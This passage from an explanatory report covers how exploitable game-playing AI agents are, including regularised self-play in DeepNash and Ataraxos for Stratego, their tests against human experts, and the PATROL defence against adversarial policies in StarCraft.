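An exploiter's failure near the end of the training run is not a full test of the finished program, because the main agents are still changing while the exploiter trains and it has limited time to succeed. The equivalent of the attacks on KataGo would be to freeze the final AlphaStar agent and train new adversaries against it alone, with a stated budget. Czempin and Gleave ran this kind of test on their small populations. They left out most of the league's other features to measure the effect of population size.

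### Learning an equilibrium without a population

A program whose strategy is already close to an equilibrium needs no list of exploits, because no opponent can gain much against it. Researchers have pursued this goal mainly in games with hidden information, where self-play tends to go in circles. One way to stop the circling is *regularisation*, which penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy $\rho$. Training then aims at

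$$\max_\pi\;u(\pi,\bar\pi)-\tau\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$$

where $\bar\pi$ is a frozen copy of the current policy, KL measures how far $\pi$ is from $\rho$, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In rock-paper-scissors with a uniformly random reference, the best policy under this penalty plays each hand with probability proportional to $e^{u/\tau}$, where $u$ is the hand's expected payoff against the current policy. With $\tau=1$ and a starting policy that always plays rock, the next policy plays rock 24% of the time, paper 67% and scissors 9%. This lowers exploitability from 1 to 0.42, and repeating the calculation gives 0.19, 0.15 and 0.09. The policy still cycles, but it gets closer to playing each hand a third of the time.

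If $\tau$ is below about 0.58, the circles no longer shrink when the learner moves all the way to its new response each time. Smaller steps restore convergence. In most games the penalty also shifts the equilibrium away from the true one, so the learner eventually has to weaken the penalty and then take smaller steps.

DeepNash, a DeepMind program for the board game Stratego, uses a method of this kind called Regularized Nash Dynamics. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. DeepNash trains with one reference policy until its play stabilizes, adopts the resulting policy as the new reference, and repeats. According to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the aim is to approximate a Nash equilibrium. The paper reports that DeepNash was tested against existing bots and human experts, and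 that it reached third place in the Gravon website's ranking.

That ranking is weak evidence of how exploitable DeepNash is. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on Gravon, but that most strong players had already left the site. Its opponents also did not know they were playing a bot with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and use it again. At the 2023 world championship, where players knew this, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who played it beat it. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works, so researchers cannot train an adversary against it now.

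Sokota and colleagues built a stronger Stratego program, Ataraxos, for less than $8,000 in computing. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that the work was published in *Nature*. Ataraxos also learns by regularised self-play, starting with a strong penalty and large steps and gradually reducing both. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the penalty too quickly brought fast early gains but made the policy too predictable and often easy to exploit, while weakening it too slowly held back the program's playing strength.

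Before each move, Ataraxos also searches ahead. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out possible moves from a sample of these predictions, using its own policy for both players. Relying on a single model of the opponent is risky here too. Without a penalty for departing from the learned policy, the search lowered the program's Elo rating from 2,095 to 1,733. Sokota and colleagues suggest that the search exploited peculiarities of the program's own network that other opponents do not share. With the penalty, the search raised the rating from 2,095 to 2,218.

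Ataraxos faced a more demanding human test than DeepNash did. Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played 20 games against it over three weeks. He knew it would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games, and received a bonus for every win or draw. He won one game, drew four and lost fifteen. At the 2025 world championship, visitors won two of 40 games against it.

Niemeijer also played 100 games of Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces each. In the first 50, against a version without search, he won 21, lost 26 and drew 3. In the next 50, the program used search but chose its starting arrangements in the same way as before. He won 14, lost 31 and drew 5, so whatever he had learned about the program's habits did not outweigh the effect of the search.

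These results make an obvious, easily learned exploit unlikely, but they do not rule out one like the cyclic attack. KataGo also beat human professionals before a trained adversary exposed its weakness. The main evaluation of Ataraxos tests it against humans and older bots, but not against an adversary trained to beat the frozen program. Such a test looks affordable, since the original attack on KataGo used about 10% of KataGo's training compute. The same share for Ataraxos would cost under $800, plus the cost of playing against its search. The code is public, so an outside group could run the test.

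### A provable defence and a changed attack

Wenbo Guo and others published PATROL in 2023 as a provable defence against adversarial policies in two-player games. It treats training as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds to it. The defender is the leader, and has to find a policy that still does well after the attacker adapts. This is close to the min-max objective, so the defence depends heavily on its assumptions about who the attacker is and how it can respond.

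Peng and colleagues tested PATROL on a very small StarCraft map where the victim controls one soldier against another. Their neutral adversaries reduced the undefended victim's win rate from 100% to 4%. With PATROL, the victim won 82% of games under attack and 98% of games without an attack, so it avoided the large loss of ordinary skill that simple retraining had caused. When they changed the number of adversarial units and retrained the adversaries, the win rate under attack fell to 38%.

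The defended soldier still did much better than the undefended one but lost most of its games. PATROL's theory covers one victim and one adversary with directly opposed interests, and Peng and colleagues add that it assumes the defender knows the attacker in advance. Their second attack both departed from this setting and retrained the adversaries. Either change could have caused the drop to 38%, so the result doesn't show how well PATROL would do against a single retrained adversary under the conditions its proof assumes.
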